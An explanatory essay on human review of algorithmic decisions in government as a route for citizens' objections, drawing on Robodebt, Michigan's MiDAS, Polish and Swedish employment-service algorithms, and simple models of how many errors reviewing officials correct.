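# Human review of algorithmic decisions in government as a channel for citizens' objections

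## How people's objections reach government, and what automation removes

Governments use computers to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud, or which applicant comes first. The computer produces an *algorithmic output*, which can be a score, flag, ranking, recommendation, draft or finished decision about somebody's case. *Human-in-the-loop review* is a safeguard in which an official examines that output and can accept, change or reject it, either before it takes effect or after somebody objects. Some legal systems now give people a right to this review.

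The usual argument for it is accuracy, since a person may catch a machine's mistakes. Review also has a political use that gets less attention. An official who can change an output is somebody to object to, and an objection that reaches one official may travel further, to the people who run the system. How much citizens need that depends on what they had before the computer arrived. ("Citizen" here means anyone subject to a government decision, whatever their nationality.)

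### The ordinary routes

In an invented case, a housing office stops a woman's rent allowance because its records show a partner living at her address, although the partner moved out in March. She can take the new lease to her caseworker. She can file a complaint about how the office treated her, or an appeal, which asks a senior official, a tribunal or a court to decide the matter again. If that fails, she can write to a newspaper or to her member of parliament, whose staff will ask the office for an explanation. Each of these is a *feedback channel*, a route by which people affected by a decision can make government correct that decision or its general practice.

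Talking to a caseworker takes the least effort of these channels and is probably the most common. Caseworkers, tax inspectors and police officers are *street-level officials*, public employees who apply policy to individuals and have some discretion in doing it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives examples of this discretion, such as deciding whether an applicant is employable, or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay, so that the grant should ignore their income. The paper draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that the decisions and routines of such officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If Lipsky is right, a conversation with a caseworker can affect more than one case. For example, a caseworker who has heard from ten claimants that a partner has moved out might start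 asking about this before stopping a payment, which changes the policy in practice without anyone ordering it.

*Contestation* means disputing a decision, the facts behind it, or the category in which an official or a computer has placed someone. *Influence* is the power of citizens' objections to change later decisions, rules or systems, beyond the case in dispute. The woman in that example who gets her allowance back has successfully contested the decision, but she has had influence only if the office stops relying on outdated addresses. An agency can correct errors generously and still learn nothing from them, because repaying the few people who complain often costs less than fixing the records. Those who never complain then go on losing money.

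Citizens also have formal protections beyond the caseworker. Bovens and Zouridis write that in the Netherlands, municipal legal staff used to check welfare decisions before they went out, the law requires agencies to hear objections afterwards, and a citizen can then go to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer. Legislatures and courts built most of these protections over the twentieth century to restrain officials who had too much discretion, and designed them for decisions made by people.

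### Objecting to a category nobody can see

All of these routes begin with someone who knows that something has happened to her. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) build their argument in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* on that condition. They take the idea that classifications of people are "interactive" from the philosopher Ian Hacking. People who learn how an institution has sorted them may grow into the label. They may also dispute its definition, its boundary or their own place in it, and the officials who drew up the categories may then adjust them. This feedback loop is visible because the people in it know they are taking part.

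Machine learning, in which a program derives its sorting rules from data, disturbs the loop in two places. First, the categories may have no ordinary name. People know what it means to be married or Irish and can argue about whether they are, but they would not recognise a cluster of people with similar payment histories and phone habits as a group they belong to. Farrell and Fourcade add that even specialists often cannot explain how the systems they designed arrive at such groups. Second, the program can update itself without anyone's objections. It assigns people to categories, records how they respond to cues, and reassigns them, in what Farrell and Fourcade call a closed loop. The program responds constantly to people's behaviour, but it does not take their reasoned complaints as input.

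Farrell and Fourcade's best illustration is American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged borrowers by sex, race or marital status, and refused loans across whole Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Anyone who looked at a map could see the injustice, so the people inside the red line knew who shared their grievance. After legislators banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Each rejected borrower now had her own score and no obvious allies. Later models used signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade think the racial disparities persisted but became harder to see and to organise against.

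The essay's account of the closed loop applies less to government than the essay suggests. Its examples are mostly lenders and online platforms, which watch people continuously and re-sort them within seconds. A benefits office that runs a fraud model over its files every few months doesn't do this. The essay's point about knowledge applies much better. A claimant who gets a letter asking for bank statements may not know that the office chose her because of a risk score, in which case she can send the statements but can't dispute the score.

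### Discretion moves to the designers

A person who goes to a government office to argue against a decision may find that the official at the desk can no longer help. Bovens and Zouridis anticipated this from technology much simpler than machine learning. In what they call a *screen-level* agency, officials still meet the public but work through fixed electronic templates and decision trees, which determine much of what officials used to decide themselves. In a *system-level* agency, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and system analysts and software designers make the important choices.

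Dutch student grants went through this change. Officers at the State Student Grants Department once had great freedom to decide whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad books. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how things were going. In the mid-1960s the department began to mechanise, at first only to store information and print the officers' decisions. But the computer required formal criteria, as did the growing number of students in the scheme. The department gradually had to spell out judgments that officers had made by feel, and officers no longer made the ones that were written into the software.

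The program's designers now exercise that discretion. When they choose which incomes count, or what the program does with a blank field, they make a decision for every student at once. Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had virtually perfected the implementation of the law, but they worried that the safeguards were still designed for street-level officials, while the power now belonged to people whom applicants never met. They also worried that nobody had worked out how to secure fairness in difficult cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later returned to the argument with two newer case studies, and the question of checks and balances was still open.

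Replacing officials with algorithms does the most harm in difficult cases. Farrell (2026), in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?*, which reprints the review article "AI as Governance", cites a comparison of algorithms with street-level officials by the computer scientists Alkhatib and Bernstein. An official who meets a case that the rules did not foresee can stop, ask what the rule is for, and adjust the category before deciding. Algorithms in the same position "execute their pre-trained classification boundary", possibly with great and mistaken confidence. If a foster parent's allowance arrives in a form that resembles wages, the system will classify that parent as a wage earner, and it will do the same with the next one. The system can improve only if somebody notices the error, objects, and reaches whoever can change the boundary.

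Organisations can also prevent objections from reaching anyone who can act on them. Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, calls such an arrangement an accountability sink. It "has to break a link" by keeping the affected person's response from changing how the system operates. The reading note *Accountability sinks*, which quotes the passage, gives the example of a hotel company whose management cuts the cleaning staff. When a guest's room is not ready, the clerk can offer a voucher and an apology, but the guest's anger does not reach management. Davies adds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, a caseworker who can only read out what is on the screen cannot be accountable for the decision, just like the clerk.

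### Robodebt

The best-documented case of this is the Australian scheme commonly called "Robodebt", which ran from 2015 to 2020. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, looked for past overpayments and demanded the money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

For years the department had already been comparing what employers reported paying a person with what that person had declared. Each year it selected about 20,000 files for staff to examine, choosing those with the largest gaps and the likeliest overpayments. *Handling of personal information*, by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes the procedure before July 2016: a compliance officer contacted the person, asked for more information, and stayed involved throughout. A gap between the two records was therefore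 treated as a reason to ask for an explanation, and the officer who asked for it also heard the person's answer.

The new scheme aimed to remove most of that human work. *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (King, 2023) reports that the automated process scrutinised payments to almost 900,000 people for the years 2010 to 2013. When the department had no other information that it would accept, the system automatically applied income averaging, according to the extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It spread a person's earnings for a period, often the whole tax year, evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had really earned in each one.

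To illustrate the problem, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. The job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights the worker earns nothing, truthfully declares this, and receives the full benefit. The tax office has only the total for the year, $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

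| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $200 |
| Correct benefit | $500 | $300 |
| "Overpayment" across 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

The worker owes nothing but gets a bill for $2,600, because averaging has moved wages from fortnights in which the worker claimed no benefit into fortnights in which the worker did. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, which may be why it looked reasonable, but benefit claimants' earnings often vary. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works badly for irregular workers and worse for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Whiteford had raised the problem in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's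 *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

A compliance officer would have cleared up the warehouse worker's case with one question about dates. Under Robodebt, the worker had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. The scheme needed no machine learning, only data matching and simple division. Davies's broken link explains what went wrong, rather than Farrell and Fourcade's hidden categories, because the victims knew that the government had classed them as debtors.

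People objected through every channel on the list. A recipient could ask the department for an internal review. The official who ran those reviews told the Royal Commission they had never read a key 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were not legally enforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

That finding came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that re-decides government decisions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Justice Kyrou explains that first-tier hearings were private, the applicant was the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Other debtors therefore could not learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against averaging in 2017, and similar rulings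 followed. The department neither appealed nor changed course. The Commission said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By not appealing to the second tier, the department also kept the cases from becoming public.

The tribunal members who heard Robodebt cases were human reviewers with full authority to override decisions, and they examined the facts and got the law right. The applicants before them won, but the system went on sending out the same false debts. Carney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2023) estimates that only five in every 10,000 unlawful debts (0.05 per cent) reached the tribunal. The Federal Court, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, later said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by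 appealing and letting a court settle the question.

Public criticism and official oversight were slow to change Robodebt. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses Holmes's preface, which lists the tribunal, the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the office coordinating government legal work as checks that did nothing to hinder the scheme. A Senate committee called for a Royal Commission in the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), and the government set one up that August, nearly three years after it stopped relying solely on averaging.

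Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme seem intended to repair the channels through which objections reach government. The Commission wanted the department to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions and put them before senior officials, the tribunal's successor to publish such decisions, and managers to respond to what frontline staff tell them. For automated decisions, it asked for a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation and published rules. The government accepted 56 recommendations, outright or in principle, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. But that same month Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still asking for a law to govern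 automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

Nor was Australia alone, since Michigan had its own automated hunt for benefit fraud.

### States that need fewer people

Robodebt happened in a democracy, where working courts and a free press eventually stopped it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about what happens to these last-resort checks. They claim that states respond to people partly through explicit means such as elections, and partly, perhaps mainly, because states need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a population that mostly complies without force. Historically, that need gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

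Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be more independent of its citizens because it depends less on taxing them. They argue that every state would drift towards that position if AI systems came to produce most of the economic value and did the administration and policing too. Officials also use human judgment when they apply laws, and a police officer or clerk can balk at an order. Replacing them with software removes that resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and oversight boards to survive in form, while decisions grow too complex for people to examine without more AI.

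This forecast rests on an imperfect analogy. Oil states mostly began with weak representative institutions, whereas the countries now automating their welfare offices have long-established ones, and the paper includes no measured case of a government becoming less responsive because it automated. Robodebt fits the thesis only in part. The Australian state of 2016 depended on its citizens for nearly everything, yet it ignored a great many of them for three years. Those it ignored were people on benefits, whom Carney counts among the most vulnerable and stigmatised in the country, which is consistent with the idea that governments listen least to those they need least. But the case also shows that a government can stop listening to people while it still depends heavily on its population.

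### How well the old channels worked

Caseworkers' discretion could hurt people as well as help them. The Dutch grant officers who rang students to ask after their progress also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. Students in the same circumstances got different grants from different officers.

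Farrell and Fourcade concede that the old bureaucracies at their worst ignored public complaints altogether, and that democratic governments often ignored inconvenient ones, especially from marginalised groups. The problem Davies illustrates with his hotel clerk also arises without an algorithm. A fair comparison would therefore be between automated agencies and government offices as they actually work, but Farrell finds remarkably little research that systematically compares ordinary bureaucratic decisions with algorithmic ones.

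Researchers also dispute whether automation removes discretion from front-line officials. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI redistributes discretion by taking over routine work and leaving officials more time for complicated cases. They cite SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants use its alerts as starting points for investigation and can dismiss them. SALER is a decent example of a tool that leaves judgment with officials, but it monitors contracts, not welfare claimants. Goldsmith and Yang's paper is conceptual, and they accept that the effect depends heavily on the task. Robodebt's designers could also have used the computer to choose files and left compliance officers to ask the questions, which was the arrangement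 until 2016.

The optimists' best argument is that AI could improve citizens' access to government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, share the fear that AI will push agencies towards the system-level form and concentrate control in few hands. But they also think much of the harm so far has come from automation that was too crude. For example, American tax authorities audit a high proportion of poor families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a rule-based program to process. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. They also imagine consultations with millions of people, and personal AI agents that argue for a citizen's interests before an agency.

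An agent of that kind could have helped the warehouse worker by finding the payslips, explaining averaging and drafting the appeal in an evening. Appeals might have risen from five in 10,000 to several hundred. That would have meant many more people contesting decisions, and perhaps more influence for them too, since a department finds it harder to overlook many cases it has lost than a few. But the tribunal had already told the department in 2017 what was wrong, and the department was free to carry on.

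## How a reviewing official can act on an objection

The tribunal heard Robodebt cases only after the department had sent its bill. Most reviewers work inside the agency and see a case sooner. In the invented housing case, suppose that a program now compares address records every month and recommends which rent allowances to stop, and that an official must confirm each stop. The woman's record still lists the partner who moved out. Her account can get lost at any of the several steps between the program's recommendation and a corrected payment.

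### From output to record

The program produces its output from the data the office holds. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the process formally, using employment services as an example. A person's *state* is everything that is true of them. Part of it becomes *features*, the entries a program can process. The program uses the features to make a prediction, such as the person's chance of finding work within three months, and then recommends a treatment. An official chooses the treatment the person gets, and may use facts that never became features.

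In the housing case, the features include the old address but not the partner's departure. An official who looks only at the features can catch a calculation error but cannot discover that the record is out of date. However, the facts outside the computer also include the applicant's appearance and perhaps race. As Tschiatschek and colleagues point out, an official who is free to use such facts to correct an error can also act on prejudice.

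Next, the official sees the output with part of the file. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors could override the program. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that the screen made it hard to tell whether a profile suited the person.

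The official may or may not hear the person's own account at this point. Every Polish jobseeker had an interview, and so had some chance to speak. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, analyses the questionnaire used in the interview and how the program scored the answers. The ministry had kept both secret, but an online journal published a leaked copy of the questionnaire, and campaigners later won access to the scoring in court. Of the 24 questions, eight were answered from registration data, and the counsellor chose preset answers for the rest. Each answer carried from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". A person whose main reason for registering was health insurance got 4 points, and one who wanted training got none. Somebody who wanted both had to be recorded as wanting only one. Applicants did not know which answers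 the counsellor had entered, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a report on Polish welfare systems.

Sweden's employment service gives people a better chance to be heard. A jobseeker registers online, books a remote meeting and talks to a caseworker within two weeks (Rambjer, 2025, *Prediction versus Discretion*). The caseworker can correct the information or add to it before deciding whether the person will search for work alone or join a support programme.

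Plans for human oversight often skip this step. NERI's *Tracing the Human in AI 'Oversight'* (2026), a set of slides from an Irish research institute, observes that the "human" in the EU's AI Act is mostly the official or operator, while the affected citizen is largely absent from the mechanism. An official can provide this kind of oversight without ever hearing from the public.

The official then accepts the output or overrides it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think an effective reviewer needs four things:

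- *causal power*, a real way to change the result;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of what is wrong and what would fix it;
- *self-control*, which includes staying attentive and carrying a decision through;
- *fitting intentions*, or wanting to do the job properly.

Agencies can undermine each of these, even if officials feel no psychological pull towards the computer's answer. Some Polish managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues warn that officials may let a bad output stand if they have to file a report only when they override it. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt employees who were supposed to validate debt notices processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

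If the official confirms the decision to stop the woman's benefits, she gets a notice and may then object. The notice needs to name the address record so that she knows to send her new lease. If it says only that she no longer qualifies, she has nothing specific to dispute.

Poland's health service has an unusually quick way to handle objections. A system called e-WUŚ checks each patient's insurance before a visit, and bad data have caused thousands of errors. A patient whom the system lists as uninsured can sign a statement disagreeing, see the doctor anyway, and send proof such as payslips within two weeks. GISWatch reports that this works well in most cases. It works less well for migrants without the national ID number that the system requires, and for homeless people without papers. The job-centre profiles offered nothing similar. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*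 reports that about a third of unemployed people were placed in the lowest profile with no possibility of appeal.

A second official who reconsiders the case should have the woman's evidence and the first official's reasons. But if the second official checks only the same address database, they will confirm the mistake.

Even when an objection succeeds, the official may not fully act on it. If the second official restarts the payment without correcting the address, next month's comparison will stop it again. And if the official corrects the address but doesn't record why the first decision was wrong, nobody can count how often such errors happen.

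### Four places to put the official

Agencies choose where in this sequence an official looks at the case, and that choice largely determines whether the citizen can speak before the decision.

| Arrangement | Cases an official sees | Can the person speak before the decision? | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | All | Yes, if the agency holds a meeting or invites comments first | Little time for each case |
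| Review of flagged cases | Those that a score or rule selects | Only people with a flag, and only if the official contacts them | Errors that raise no flag |
| Review on request | Those where the person asks | Usually not, unless the agency sends a draft decision first | People who do not know or do not ask |
| Independent appeal | Those that reach a tribunal or court | No | Delay and few appellants |

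Officials in both Sweden and Poland approved every output. Although this sounds like the most protective form of review, only the Swedish officials received the person's own information in a form that could readily change the decision. An agency could also approve every output without contacting anyone, as in the housing case.

Reviewing flagged cases can help citizens when the flag leads officials to ask a question, as it did in Australia before Robodebt. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's agents rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. It is unclear from that figure alone how many of these had an innocent explanation.

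A flagging system also has to identify its own doubtful cases. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because a program may have no way to pass an uncertain case to a person. Errors made with high confidence are worse, because nothing marks them as doubtful.

How doubtful should an output be before an official opens the file? *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, offers a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the output is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review, and h the chance that the case is still wrong after review. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + hL. Review is therefore cheaper when

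q < 1 − h − c/L.

Suppose a review costs $20 and h is 5 per cent. If the agency treats an error as a $200 loss, it should review outputs that are less than 85 per cent likely to be right. If it counts the eviction that might follow as, say, a $10,000 loss, the threshold rises to almost 95 per cent. The formula does not specify whose losses to include in L, and an agency that includes only its own will send far fewer cases to an official.

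Review on request and independent appeal normally start after the decision. The e-WUŚ procedure is an exception worth copying, because the objection suspends the effect of the output while the person looks for evidence. A tribunal is independent of the agency, which matters most when the agency's own rule is wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

### How many errors survive

A small model makes it easier to see where corrections disappear. The share of wrong outputs that officials correct is

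r × s × d × o.

Here r is the share of wrong outputs that an official reviews, and s is the share of those reviewed outputs for which the official has the facts that contradict the output. The chance that the official then notices the error is d, and the chance that the official acts on it is o. Each number after r applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the numbers can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, s and much of d depend on epistemic access, while o depends mainly on causal power and intentions.

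In a hypothetical example, a program produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. Officials review every output (r = 1). They have facts that contradict the output in 60 per cent of the wrong cases (s = 0.6), notice half of those errors (d = 0.5), and act on 80 per cent of the errors they notice (o = 0.8). They therefore correct 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of the errors, or 240, and 760 remain. If they also wrongly override 1 per cent of the 9,000 correct outputs, they add 90 errors, which brings the total to 850 wrong decisions.

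The officials' work has reduced the errors by only 150. If they had wrongly overridden 2.7 per cent of the right outputs, they would have removed no errors on balance. Review can also become harmful if the program improves while the officials stay the same. With 200 wrong outputs instead of 1,000, the officials correct 48 and wrongly override 98 right ones, which raises the number of errors to 250.

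Something like this may have happened in Sweden. Rambjer used the near-random allocation of jobseekers to caseworkers to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Among people left to search for work alone, the share who found jobs was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than under the algorithm's, which suggests that caseworkers had passed over some people who needed help more. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers' deviations also lowered employment overall. Poor judgement of people's prospects does not seem to fully explain these results, and Rambjer suspects that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. Establishing whether an override corrected an error therefore requires checking what happens to the person.

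The weakest of the four factors deserves attention, because the share corrected can never exceed it. The next table, also an illustration, changes one condition at a time and then raises the weakest factor to 0.9.

| Situation | r | s | d | o | Corrected, of 1,000 | After raising the weakest to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 240 | 432 |
| Flags miss most errors | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 72 | 216 |
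| Nobody asks the person | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 | 360 |
| Managers discourage overrides | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 270 |

An agency whose managers discourage overrides would gain almost nothing from training its officials to spot errors. Doubling d to 1 would raise the number of corrections from 30 to 60.

The factors also affect one another. An office that reviews everything with the same staff has less time for each case, so d may fall as r rises. Sterz and colleagues mention the reverse possibility, in which a tool sets aside the obviously sound outputs so that officials can concentrate on the rest. Asking the person for their account raises s, and probably d as well, since someone who says "my partner left in March" has shown the official where the error is.

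*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies a similar chain of probabilities to American data in a simulation. From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food benefit, if their overpayments and underpayments reach 6 per cent of benefits. The paper simulates checks by experienced staff before benefits are paid. In one version, a language model reads the case file and flags possible errors. The simulation assumes that the model flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check. If staff check every flag, they correct 64 per cent of the visible errors. Errors that leave no trace in the file, such as unreported income from a job, stay uncorrected.

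Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, this flag-only review brought 19 below it. That number ranged from 14 to 27 when Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error the model could detect, which affected the result more than any other assumption. A combined version, in which staff also searched unflagged cases in order of risk, brought 26 below 6 per cent. The detection probabilities are assumed, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can find SNAP errors this reliably. But the result fits the simple model, in which more checking of the same file achieves little once officials have used the information in it.

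Applicants could supply some of the missing facts, but they have good reason to call about rent the office forgot to deduct and no reason to mention an undeclared job. Objections therefore mainly correct errors that hurt the people who object. This isn't a flaw in objections as a protection for citizens, but an agency can't rely on them to make its payments accurate.

Suppose the worked example also has an appeal stage, where all 850 wrong decisions hurt the person concerned, one in ten of those people objects, and a second official corrects 65 per cent of the cases appealed. The official would then correct 55 of the 85 cases, leaving 795 wrong decisions in place. Doubling the number of objectors would raise the number corrected to about 110, whereas a flawless official would raise it only to 85. If wrong decisions reached the tribunal at the same rate as unlawful Robodebt debts, fewer than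 one of the 850 would reach it.

### How to read an override rate

In the worked example, officials override 330 of 10,000 outputs, or 3.3 per cent. Agencies can count overrides easily, but a low rate doesn't prove that the program works. For example, two hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 outputs and override 1 per cent of them. In each office, 80 overrides are corrections and 20 are mistakes. The first office's program produces 100 wrong outputs, of which officials miss 20, so 40 decisions are wrong after review. The second office's program produces 1,000 wrong outputs, of which officials miss 920, so 940 decisions are wrong after review.

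A high rate of overrides is just as ambiguous. The program may be bad, or officials may be rejecting sound outputs out of habit or prejudice.

Regulators have started to ask for better evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats routine agreement as a warning sign when reviewers cannot show that they genuinely assessed the outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests measuring how many errors officials detect as well as how often they override. One way to measure detection is to plant known errors among the real cases, without affecting real people, and see which officials catch them. If officials catch only 10 of 100 planted errors, their low override rate does not show that the program's decisions are sound.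 Auditors can also re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those where the official agreed with the program.

Successful appeals can also show that a system makes too many errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains how, using social media posts that a platform removes. Each time the platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes one error, so the reversals set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3 per cent of removals will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000. It has missed its target unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were themselves mistakes, even if the people who appealed were not typical of everyone whose posts were removed. A small number of reversals would not show that the platform had met the target, because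 people with wrongly removed posts may not have appealed, and the second reviewers may share the first system's misreading of the rules.

The method only partly applies to welfare offices. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals that rest on new evidence, and the woman's lease is new evidence. By their definition, the housing office made no error when it stopped her allowance, because it followed its rules on the file it had. From her point of view the decision was still wrong, and an agency that counts only errors that fit their definition will not learn how poor its files are.

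### The same error in the next case

An official who corrects one case changes only that result. The Polish scoring formula added one point to every woman's score. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the lowest profile, which in practice shut people out of most programmes. A man who scored 59 stayed in the middle profile, but a woman who gave the same answers scored 60 and went into the lowest. A counsellor could override her profile, but the program would still add the point for the next woman. The counsellor might not recognise the problem, because a single file doesn't show how a man with the same answers would have scored.

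Some errors become visible only when someone compares many cases, so officials have to record what they changed and why. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to keep a log of overrides with reasons. The EDPS wants agencies to record and analyse every override. Swedish caseworkers already have to give a reason when they depart from a recommended programme, and Rambjer used those reasons to test whether the caseworkers were misjudging people's prospects.

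In the worked example, officials who correct 240 errors a year without a log will face another 1,000 errors the next year. If a log shows that 150 of the 240 came from old addresses, the agency can fix the address data, which also helps people whose cases no official corrected. The EDPS concludes that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed.

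## What officials have corrected, and for whom

The worked examples used invented error rates because real ones are rare. To measure them, someone has to go back, establish which outputs were wrong, and find out whether an official had looked at them. Michigan did this after a scandal over MiDAS, a computer system that its Unemployment Insurance Agency used for almost two years to judge people guilty of benefit fraud. Staff took part in some of these cases but not others, and the state later re-examined both sets.

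### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS went into use in October 2013. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that the agency spent more than $44 million on it and expected to cut over 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Under the old system a person had to review each accusation, but MiDAS could issue a fraud finding and a penalty without anyone looking at the case. The number of suspected frauds rose fivefold. The penalty was four times the amount supposedly obtained by fraud, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

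Accused claimants had little chance to explain. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* cites an advocacy group's account that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data, however minor, as fraud, and that claimants had 10 days to respond. Charette writes that the notices' design almost ensured that somebody would accidentally admit to fraud. A claimant's reply, which should be the first correction to a bad record, could therefore become evidence against the claimant.

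Charette also gives the results of the state's full review. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings | Findings that stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 | about 6,000 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 | about 12,600 |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it, and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* gives it as the rate for the whole period. It comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases, which would have contained roughly 20,500 wrong findings. If those cases were all among the 40,195 that MiDAS decided alone, the figure is compatible with the 85 per cent error rate for the whole group, because it implies about 13,700 wrong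 findings (75 per cent) among the other 18,200 or so.

In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings reviewed so far in staff-involved cases, or 47.5 per cent. The final share was a little lower. The agency then expected to review about 28,000 such cases rather than the eventual 22,589, so it presumably reclassified some later.

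We can't tell from the table what share of MiDAS's errors the staff caught. Cases with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as the others, producing 9,900 wrong findings rather than the roughly 19,200 expected at the others' error rate. But nobody assigned the cases at random, and staff may have received different ones, such as those in which an employer had sent records. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean a proper investigation or a click. Both rows also seem to count only findings of fraud, in which case they leave out any suspicion that an official looked into and dropped. The table could therefore understate the staff's contribution as easily as exaggerate it.

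The agency made 72 per cent of its reversals because it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who lost a job partway through the quarter therefore appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. Australia adopted the same method two years later in Robodebt. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice in Michigan.

Staff had been involved in all of those roughly 4,900 cases, and the averaged wages still led to findings of fraud. An official who checks a case against the agency's method will not catch an error in the method itself.

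The averaging cases also show that "unsupported" would be a more exact word than "wrong" in the table. The agency reversed the finding in these cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Some of the people cleared may therefore have committed fraud that nobody could prove. Requiring proof is the right standard for an accusation that carries a fourfold penalty.

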